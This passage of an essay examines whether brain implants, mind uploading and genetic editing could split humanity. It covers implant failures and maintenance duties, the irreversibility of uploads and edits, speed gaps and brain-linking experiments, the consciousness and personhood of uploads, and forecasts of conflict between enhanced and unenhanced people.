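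Better technology does not necessarily help people who already have an older device. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another company, Science Corp, can now sell its own implant in Europe, but this does not repair an Argus II already in someone's eye.

### How software made up for lost electrodes

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck, nearly lost the use of his implant a month after he became Neuralink's first participant in January 2024. A robot had sewn 64 threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into his brain. He told Scientific American, in *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, that 85% of the threads had moved out of position. That disabled about 870 electrodes, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*.

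Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the implant. Its medical team preferred to gather more information first and avoid more brain surgery. Engineers changed the software instead, as Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) explains. They made it more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved the way it turned signals into cursor movements, and redesigned the interface. Arbaugh's best daily speed had risen from about 4 bits per second to 8 and then dropped to about 2. It returned to about 8 after the changes.

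The repair was impressive but incomplete. Months later, Arbaugh still could not click, so he had to select things by holding the cursor over them for 0.3 seconds. The company changed its surgery for the next participant, partly by reducing how much the brain moved during the operation, and this seemed to prevent the problem, according to The Star's *Neuralink says second brain device implant ‘went well’* (2024).

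Neuralink does not seem to have announced any removals or replacements in 2025 or 2026. Radio USA reported that in January 2026 the company claimed zero serious device-related adverse events. But the lack of announcements is weak evidence that no implants were removed or replaced. Gilbert told Kenneally that companies don't have to publish the results of failed trials.

### A life built around a device

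Even if removal were perfectly safe, many users would lose too much by stopping. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Casey Harrell explains that he agreed to surgery because losing his voice completely would have taken away his livelihood and cut him off from society. He now works full time through his implant, so he would face the same losses if he gave it up. Arbaugh also says on Neuralink's website that he found work through the company. Early participants used their implants for an average of 6.5 hours a day in one month, according to The Debrief.

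Relationships can also change in ways that removing the implant or switching it off would be unlikely to reverse, even if the symptoms came back. Kenneally describes a French study of patients with brain implants, published in 2006. The implants had worked, but within two years 65% of the patients had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationships around the illness.

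Healthy users could become dependent in a more ordinary way. Suppose a lawyer takes on 40 clients because her implant lets her work twice as fast. If it fails, she is no less able than she was before the operation, but she can properly serve only 20 of them. She may still be paying off the loan for the implant, and her firm may have dismissed the colleague who could have taken over the other 20.

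### Who has to keep an implant working

European law gives people in implant trials several protections, but it does not clearly entitle them to a working device after the trial. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish legal duties from duties found only in ethical guidelines or academic proposals.

| Protection for someone in a trial | Status in the European Union |
|---|---|
| She can leave at any time | Law |
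| She learns before agreeing what will happen when the trial ends | Law |
| A scheme exists to compensate her for harm from the trial | Law |
| Researchers plan her care after the trial | International guidelines |
| She can keep using a device that benefits her | Proposal, partly based on guidelines |
| Insurance explicitly covers the maker's bankruptcy | Proposal, supported by UNESCO's non-binding recommendation |

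Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also argue that forcing someone to give up her implant would violate European law and human rights. But researchers may turn away volunteers who say from the start that they would refuse removal, since an infection or another complication could make removal necessary. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues add that critics of forced removal can overlook doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm.

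Some ethicists would base the right to keep an implant on neurorights. *Consent in flux* describes Cassinadri and Ienca's argument that removing a device against its user's will violates her mental integrity and the continuity of her identity, because the device has become part of her mind. But a right to keep her implant would not have been enough for Leggett, who also needed someone to replace the battery and treat an infection.

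The physician Joseph Fins has proposed a stronger duty, non-abandonment, under which researchers and sponsors who give someone an implant would have to provide and pay for continuing care. But Hansson (2021), in *The ethics of explantation*, quotes researchers who found that most sponsors of brain implant trials pay for neither removal nor a rechargeable battery. In the United States, health insurers may also refuse to pay for upkeep because the device is still experimental, according to the *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. The proceedings of the 13th meeting warn of "deprivation harms", in which patients lose a restored ability or fall ill again because they cannot maintain their device.

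Supporting an old implant would cost the most per user when few people have it. Suppose it takes ten engineers, at $200,000 a year each, to keep the implant working. That comes to about $5,700 per user per year with 350 users, but only 20 cents with ten million. The first people to get an implant would therefore face the greatest risk of losing support. A popular enhancement would be much easier to keep working after its maker went bankrupt than an experimental one, provided the company had to hand over its designs and software.

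Most of these duties protect people in trials. A healthy person who bought an enhancement would depend much more on her contract with the company, including any terms that cover the company's failure.

### Why an upload could not come back

Mapping a brain means slicing it up, which Zanichelli and colleagues call inherently destructive, so an upload has no original brain to go back to.

Gradual replacement would delay the point of no return. If each artificial part destroyed the neuron it replaced, a person could stop halfway but could not undo the replacements already made, since surgeons would have to grow new neurons and connect each one to thousands of others exactly as before. If the parts only silenced the neurons and left them in place, for a while she might be able to switch back. But she would lose whatever she had learned since the parts took over, and the silent neurons might degenerate.

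If a scan left the brain intact, the original person would not need to go back, but this would not help an upload who wanted to. Suppose DigiDave, the digital copy in Chalmers' example, regretted his situation after a year. He could rejoin BioDave, the original, in their old body only if someone could write a year of memories into BioDave's brain, which nobody knows how to do. BioDave would also have lived through a different year, and might not want DigiDave's memories.

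A stored copy of the scan could restart the upload on another computer, but to return to a body she would need a living brain with the same connections as her old one. A clone grown from her DNA would not have those connections, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording just one bit for each of 100 trillion connections would take 12,500 gigabytes. The clone would be a new person, much like a twin born decades later, with a brain shaped by its own life.

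Stored copies would still let uploads undo some mistakes. If someone edited her mind and disliked the result, she could have an earlier version run. But the earlier version would remember nothing that happened after the copy was made, and the edited version would have to either stop running or continue separately. It is as hard to say whether anyone would have "gone back" as it is to say whether an upload is the same person as the original.

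### How edited genes could fade

An adult cannot undo genetic edits made when she was an embryo. The edits are in nearly all of her trillions of cells, and any that affected how her brain developed have already had that effect. Doctors can edit the blood-forming cells of adults with sickle cell disease, but changing the DNA in an adult's neurons would not make her brain develop again.

Her descendants could lose the edits by having children with unmodified partners, and they could speed this up by choosing embryos without the edits. If one parent had an edit on one of two copies of a gene and the other parent had none, about half of their embryos would lack it.

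This works for one edit but not for many. If one parent had single copies of 20 edits, inherited independently, only about one embryo in a million would lack them all:

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

Parents could instead edit their embryos back to the original version, if anyone had kept a record of it. Each correction would risk an error, so they might reasonably prefer to let harmless edits fade.

Intermarriage can close the gap between two groups without removing the edits from the population. Suppose 1% of people have two copies of an edit that nobody else has, and everyone then chooses partners without regard to it. In the next generation, about 2% of people carry the edit, but only one in 10,000 has two copies. The group with two copies has almost disappeared, but the edit is as common as before, spread among twice as many people. If the edit turned out to be harmful, society would have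 to keep looking for it in families that might not know they carry it.

### Could a whole society stop?

A society could give up brain implants without removing them. One software update could switch off 80 million implants, while removing that many would take 80 years at a million operations a year.

A population that gave up brain-computer interfaces would have to replace the work people did with them. If interfaces had doubled lawyers' output and firms had halved their staff, switching the interfaces off would leave half of the legal work undone. Training an American lawyer takes about seven years of university, so the shortage could last most of a decade. A shortage could also happen by accident if a dominant supplier collapsed, as Second Sight did on a small scale. Governments could prepare by requiring hospitals, courts and power companies to keep enough staff in practice at working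 without interfaces, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

Stopping slowly would be far easier than stopping suddenly. If a country banned new implants but let people keep the ones they had, every implant would be gone within a lifetime, and employers could retrain their staff along the way. If it banned new genetic edits, however, families would still pass down the existing ones. In both cases the country would have to accept falling behind any rivals that carried on.

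A population could become biological again even though none of its uploads could. People who had never uploaded would go on having children as before. If none of them were left, the uploads would need frozen embryos, artificial wombs and some way to raise the babies. That might restore a biological humanity made up entirely of new people.

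## How far apart would the groups be?

Uploads could end up further from unmodified humans than any genetically edited person would, while people with brain implants would probably stay closer. An upload might think a thousand times faster than a human, have no body to have children with, and have no clear legal rights. Someone with an implant would still have a human brain and body and a legal identity.

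### Talking at different speeds

Suppose a woman pauses for five seconds before answering an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain. The upload has to wait for

5 seconds × 1,000 = 5,000 seconds ≈ 83 minutes

If the upload put its thoughts into words at 160 words per minute, the speed of ordinary conversation, it would have more than 13,000 words for her by the time she spoke. She would need 83 minutes to hear them, and the upload would live through another 58 days while she listened. The table shows how long a human's delays would last for uploads running at different speeds.

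| Speed ratio | A five-second pause | A one-minute answer | Eight hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 16 hours |
| 10 | 50 seconds | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 1.7 hours | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 83 minutes | 17 hours | 11 months |

An upload could slow down to talk to a human, but colleagues who stayed at full speed would live through six weeks during an hour's conversation. It might do this occasionally for an old friend but is unlikely to do so often. Writing would be easier. If the friend took an hour to answer an email, the upload would wait what felt like about 42 days, roughly as long as a letter once took to cross the Atlantic by sailing ship. People maintained friendships and ran colonies through such letters, but they could not talk in real time.

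Genetic editing could not produce a gap like this, because an edited brain would still be made of neurons. A person with edited genes might follow arguments that her brother could not, but they could still have a conversation. People with implants could also still talk with people without them, since no implant so far makes anyone think faster.

### Linking brains directly

People with implants might also grow apart from everyone else by sharing thoughts that nobody else could receive. According to *When Two Become One*, a paper on the ethics of linking brains, the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested more than forty years ago that implanted transmitters could let people understand each other as intimately as the two halves of one brain do. About 200 million nerve fibres connect those halves, whereas the best-known experiment linking people's brains sent one bit at a time.

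In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) divided 15 healthy adults into five groups of three and put the members of each group in separate rooms. Each group played 16 turns of a game like Tetris, in which they had to decide whether to rotate a falling block so that it would fill a gap. Two players, the Senders, could see the gap. The third, the Receiver, controlled the block but could not see the gap.

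A Sender voted to rotate the block by looking at a light that flashed 17 times a second, or voted against by looking at one that flashed 15 times a second. A flashing light produces activity at the same frequency in the visual cortex, so a computer could read the vote through scalp electrodes in about ten seconds. A magnetic coil then sent a pulse into the Receiver's visual cortex. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant yes, and a weaker one produced no flash, which meant no. The second Sender's vote followed eight seconds later. The Receiver then chose whether to rotate the block by looking at one of two flashing lights, and the Senders had one chance to send a correction.

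On average the groups got 13 of the 16 turns right, or 81%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The software also made one Sender's votes wrong in 10 of the 16 turns, and the Receivers learned to rely on the other Sender.

Very little information got through, however. Jiang and colleagues calculated that each of the Receiver's decisions reflected about a third of a bit from the reliable Sender and a twentieth of a bit from the unreliable one. A round of voting took roughly 28 seconds, so the reliable Sender conveyed about 0.012 bits per second, around a thousandth of the rate of ordinary conversation. The Receiver saw only a flash and had to know that it meant "rotate", so no thoughts were shared, and a torch could have sent the same signal.

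Progress since then has been modest. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, still treats BrainNet as the milestone for linking several people. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* reports an experiment in which a person's brain signals steered two mice with implanted electrodes. The person had eight commands to choose from, which is three bits, and the mice could not send signals back.

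In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) expects uploads to share memories and personality traits so easily that they would blend into one hive mind. If that happened, uploads would be far more distant from humans than edited people would be, because edited people would still have to talk to each other. But digital memories might be hard to share. Different brains probably store the same memory in different ways, so only copies of a single upload would start with a common format.

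### Having children

People with implants can have children with anyone. An upload could have a biological child only if someone had stored eggs, sperm or other living cells before the scan. Clinics can already keep eggs and sperm frozen for decades, and researchers have turned mouse skin cells into eggs, which might one day be possible with human cells. A human would have to carry the pregnancy, and the child would be fully human.

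Raising the child would be harder. At a speed ratio of 1,000, an upload would live for 18,000 subjective years before its daughter turned 18. If it slowed down to her speed, it would miss most of what happened among other uploads during her childhood.

Genetic editing probably wouldn't stop people from having children together. Two unrelated people already differ at several million places in their DNA, so a few thousand edits would hardly matter. Editors would probably have to rearrange whole chromosomes to create a barrier, and parents would have little reason to want one.

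### Would an upload be conscious?

Nobody doubts that a child who grows from an edited embryo is conscious, but philosophers disagree about uploads. Some think only living tissue can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

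Chalmers's main argument is about gradually replacing a man's neurons with devices. If each device works exactly as the neuron it replaces did, the man's behaviour never changes. His consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would turn a fully conscious man into an unconscious machine. If it faded, he might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain.

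The case against fading is the weaker part of the argument, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, and doctors can find the damage that explains their mistake. The man in the example would function perfectly, so a critic has to explain how he could be so mistaken about his own mind while thinking normally.

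The philosopher Wang Huaping rejects uploading on other grounds. He argues that consciousness depends on how a particular physical system uses up energy, and that copying the system's structure does not reproduce this process. An unconscious upload would be pointless for a person who hoped to live on, and a conscious upload would have its own consciousness, not hers.

### Would it be the same person?

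Chalmers sets out two arguments about identity that lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, a scan creates a digital copy of Dave, DigiDave, and leaves the original, BioDave, intact. BioDave still has Dave's body and seems to have the better claim to his house and friends, so DigiDave appears to be somebody else. It is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain would turn DigiDave into Dave. If it wouldn't, uploading that destroys the brain would kill Dave and create someone very like him.

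In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It would be odd to say that he died in, say, the 43rd month, so he seems to survive them all. If he can survive a replacement that takes years, he can presumably survive one that takes hours, minutes or an instant. But replacing a whole brain in an instant is very much like destructive uploading, which would kill him according to the first argument.

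Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, calls it the safest method, and is unsure about the others. Weber goes further in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, arguing that people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Philosophers are divided on a similar case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% towards the view that she would die.

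In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who merge with AI could end their lives without knowing it. If chips cannot be conscious, a person who replaced the parts of her brain responsible for consciousness would become what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like her but experiences nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, enough changes might leave a different person in her place.

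Schneider illustrates the problem with *Mindscan*, a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android, which receives his possessions and his legal identity. But Jake finds that he is still in the scanner, still has the tumour and must live in a colony on the Moon. He and the android have the same memories and ways of thinking, yet they cannot both be Jake. Schneider concludes that the right mental pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. For her, the real Jake is the man who follows a continuous path through space and time from the laboratory to the Moon.

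This is a strong argument against surviving as a copy, but a much weaker one against surviving gradual replacement, which leaves no second Jake and no break in his path. To argue against gradual replacement, Schneider has to rely on doubts that chips can be conscious, or on the theory that a person is her brain and body. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a shop in 2045 that sells a product called Merge, which moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The customer would die if a person is her brain and body, but she might survive if a person is a chain of connected memories and character traits, as long as the changes did not break the chain.

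Because nobody can settle which theory is correct, Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancements over chips that replace brain tissue. Implants that leave the brain in place are much less worrying. The Next Web (2019) reports that Schneider allows for AI that supplements a brain but sees the danger in replacing tissue that works normally.

These doubts affect whether humanity would split at all. Suppose a million people upload destructively. If the uploads are not conscious, those people have died and left machines behind. If the uploads are conscious but are not the same people, the originals have died and a million new people exist with their memories. In both cases, part of humanity has been replaced, but humanity has not split.

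Society might behave as though it had split anyway. Chalmers expects most people to become convinced that people survive uploading once friends and relatives have gone through partial uploading and seem unchanged. But a family might still divide bitterly if one daughter thought her mother had moved to a computer and the other thought she was dead. Editing a person's genes before birth would not make relatives disagree about whether she had died.

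### Would some people matter more than others?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancement need not give anyone a higher moral status, meaning a stronger claim to protection from harm. On his view, people have the status of persons because they can reason about what to do and hold one another to account, and everyone above a threshold of this ability has the same status. A brilliant judge reasons better than a muddled one, but both have the same right to life. After further enhancement, the brilliant judge would still be a person with that same right. Buchanan added that nobody has given a convincing account of what a higher threshold would be.

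Agar (2012) replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there could be more than one threshold. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Intermediate students differ a good deal in ability, but one who improved enough would move up to the advanced class. Similarly, all humans might share one moral status, with a higher one possible.

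Agar's explanation is that nobody can describe that higher class because belonging to it may require reasoning that humans cannot do. In that case, humans cannot properly understand it, just as nobody really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem without being able to work through the main steps of the proof. He still thinks such a status probably exists, because rocks, animals that can feel, and persons already have three different statuses, and there is no obvious limit to how much reasoning could improve. He also thinks humans should defer to sincere beings with better minds, who would probably recognise a fourth status.

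People already accept painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar fears that beings with a higher moral status might be equally justified in experimenting on humans, who would be useful test subjects because they are closely related to those beings. Humans could not count on sharing the benefits, since doctors do not put monkeys on the waiting list for drugs that monkeys helped to test. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that such beings are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. *Weak transhumanism* mentions J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement could instead lower a person's moral status.

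Buchanan's argument is more convincing. Three examples are a weak basis for predicting a fourth, and the step from sheep to people brought the ability to object to an experiment and give reasons against it. Humans would keep that ability however clever the experimenter was, so a further increase in intelligence would not repeat the change. Deferring to superior minds is also risky when the question is whether they may use the people who defer to them. But even if Agar were wrong, unmodified humans would be in danger if enough powerful people agreed with him.

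His argument covers both genetic and technological enhancement, because it depends on what a mind can do, not on how it gained that ability. But genetic enhancement is limited to brains that can grow inside a skull, while engineers could keep enlarging an upload. If there is a higher threshold, uploads are much more likely to reach it than genetically enhanced brains.

### Would the law treat an upload as a person?

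Under present law, an upload would probably not be a legal person. American states generally treat a person as dead once her whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. If technicians cut up her brain for scanning, her marriage would end and her heirs would inherit her house. The upload would be software that belonged to somebody else. Scanning a living volunteer this way would probably count as killing her.

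Courts have sometimes refused to recognise animals as legal persons because they cannot bear duties. In 2014 a New York court rejected a claim on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee, for this reason. An upload could sign contracts and pay taxes, so it would pass that test. But Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A court there would have to decide whether an emulated human brain counts as AI.

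Legislators could give uploads rights without first settling whether uploads are conscious, as they already do for companies. A company can own property and go to court, but it cannot vote, and its owners can close it down. An upload with only those rights could own a house and still have no protection against deletion. Legislators would also have to decide which version of the person owned the house. The contract in *Mindscan* gives everything to the android, while Chalmers thinks it more natural for the biological original to keep his possessions and the copy to have lesser rights.

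Gradual replacement would give uploads their best chance of being recognized as people. Suppose artificial parts replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month. No court would take away his vote after the first month. A court would later have to pick a month in which he stopped being a person, or accept that he was still one after 100 months. If it accepted that he was, other uploads could argue for the same rights because they were just like him.

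These problems don't arise for gene-edited children or people with implants. Neuralink's patients and the babies whose DNA He Jiankui edited are legal persons like anyone else.

### Would the groups fight?

In 2008, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* that humanity would fight over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to prevent that, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. He expected the war to happen late this century and kill billions of people.

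Some Cyborgs hope to prevent this war, because there would be nothing to fight over if everybody became an artilect. De Garis thinks they would bring the war closer, because an advanced Cyborg would have so much added computing power that Terrans would see little difference between it and a machine. He told Vice that a newborn with one grain of computing material in its brain would no longer be human.

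He estimates the deaths by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars, which he says killed a million people, and the two world wars, which killed far more. No war since 1945 has come close to continuing that curve. He also reports that his audiences usually divide about evenly on whether to build artilects, but a show of hands at a lecture doesn't show that people would kill over the question. His technical forecasts have done badly too. He expected that by about 2020 a handheld object could store one bit on every atom.

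The most serious part of the forecast is its account of why Terrans would strike first. Cyborgs and artilects would keep getting stronger, so Terrans would expect to lose any later war and would have to attack while they could still win. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. Rivals who want peace can end up at war this way if the stronger side cannot convincingly promise to behave well later. The danger depends on how fast the gap grows. Edited children would take decades to grow up, leaving time for treaties and intermarriage, whereas a population of uploads might double in months.

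Torres objects that merging would not save humanity even if it prevented a war, because uploads would be so different from biological humans that they would form a new species, "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the same objection, that people who merged to avoid extinction would be going extinct anyway. It also argues that most people would not want to become digital, and that the billionaires who controlled the technology would not invite everyone who wanted to.

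Calling uploads a new species settles little, because biologists' definitions of a species would classify them differently. The objection is also aimed at uploading and is weak against a merge in which people keep their brains. Altman did not think a merge had to mean uploading, although he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 he would love the "full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud. Truthdig takes him to mean that people who refused would be enslaved, but in the interview he was predicting a conflict between humans and AI if there were no merge at all. He did not say what would happen to individuals who stayed out of a merge, which is the more important question.

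The Amish offer a hopeful precedent for people who refuse to merge. They reject many modern technologies and live under laws that other people make, yet they have kept their farms and communities. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But other Americans regard the Amish as fellow citizens and have little to gain from taking their land. People who refused to merge would be much less safe if merged people came to see them as a lower kind of being, or wanted their land and energy for computers.

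### The people in between

All of these distances would matter less if most people were somewhere between the extremes. In the 1998 paper that introduced the extended mind thesis, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address, while another character, Inga, remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. If they are right, minds have never been confined to the skull, and an implant would be the latest in a long history of such extensions. *Merging Minds* traces tools for thinking together back to drawings more than 73,000 years old.

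Altman, who thought the merge had begun with phones and social media, expected it to be gradual and therefore hard to notice. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy describes a series of small steps from brain interfaces to a silicon mind. He argues that a brain interface would become part of its user, as a bicycle or a keyboard does. Even when silicon did most of the thinking, he says, "it's all still you". Schneider would reply that the person might have died at one of those steps.

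Torres accepts that humans have been combining with technology since they first made stone tools, and counts pacemakers, cochlear implants and phones as later examples. But Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that would replace it with something else. That distinction is reasonable even though nobody can say exactly where the line falls, as is also true of day and night.

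Many people could be partial users. Some would wear a headband at work and take it off at home. Others would want a one-way interface. *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want the device to be "read-only". Such people would have friends and colleagues on both sides, making it harder for either side to treat the other as strangers.

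People could still fall into distinct groups even if the possible devices cover a smooth range. Four in five Americans told Pew in 2021 that they would not want a brain chip, so many people might settle for the most advanced devices that don't require surgery. Laws also draw sharp lines across smooth scales. Someone a day short of 18 cannot vote, and a country that gave uploads fewer rights would have to decide how much of a person's brain could be artificial before she lost some of her rights.

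Thinking speed would also leave a gap between people with mostly biological brains and uploads, because no known implant doubles the speed of living neurons. Nine intermediate groups, each twice as fast as the last, could link humans to the fastest uploads, at about 1,000 times human speed, but all nine would have to consist of uploads or people with largely artificial brains.

Genetic enhancement would produce people with intermediate levels of enhancement without any planning, because the children of edited and unedited partners would inherit some of the edits. With technological enhancement, this middle group would exist only while companies sold intermediate devices. Billions of cheap headbands would put much of humanity in it. But if the best interfaces became cheap enough, people might skip the intermediate devices, just as millions of people got a mobile phone without ever having had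 a landline.
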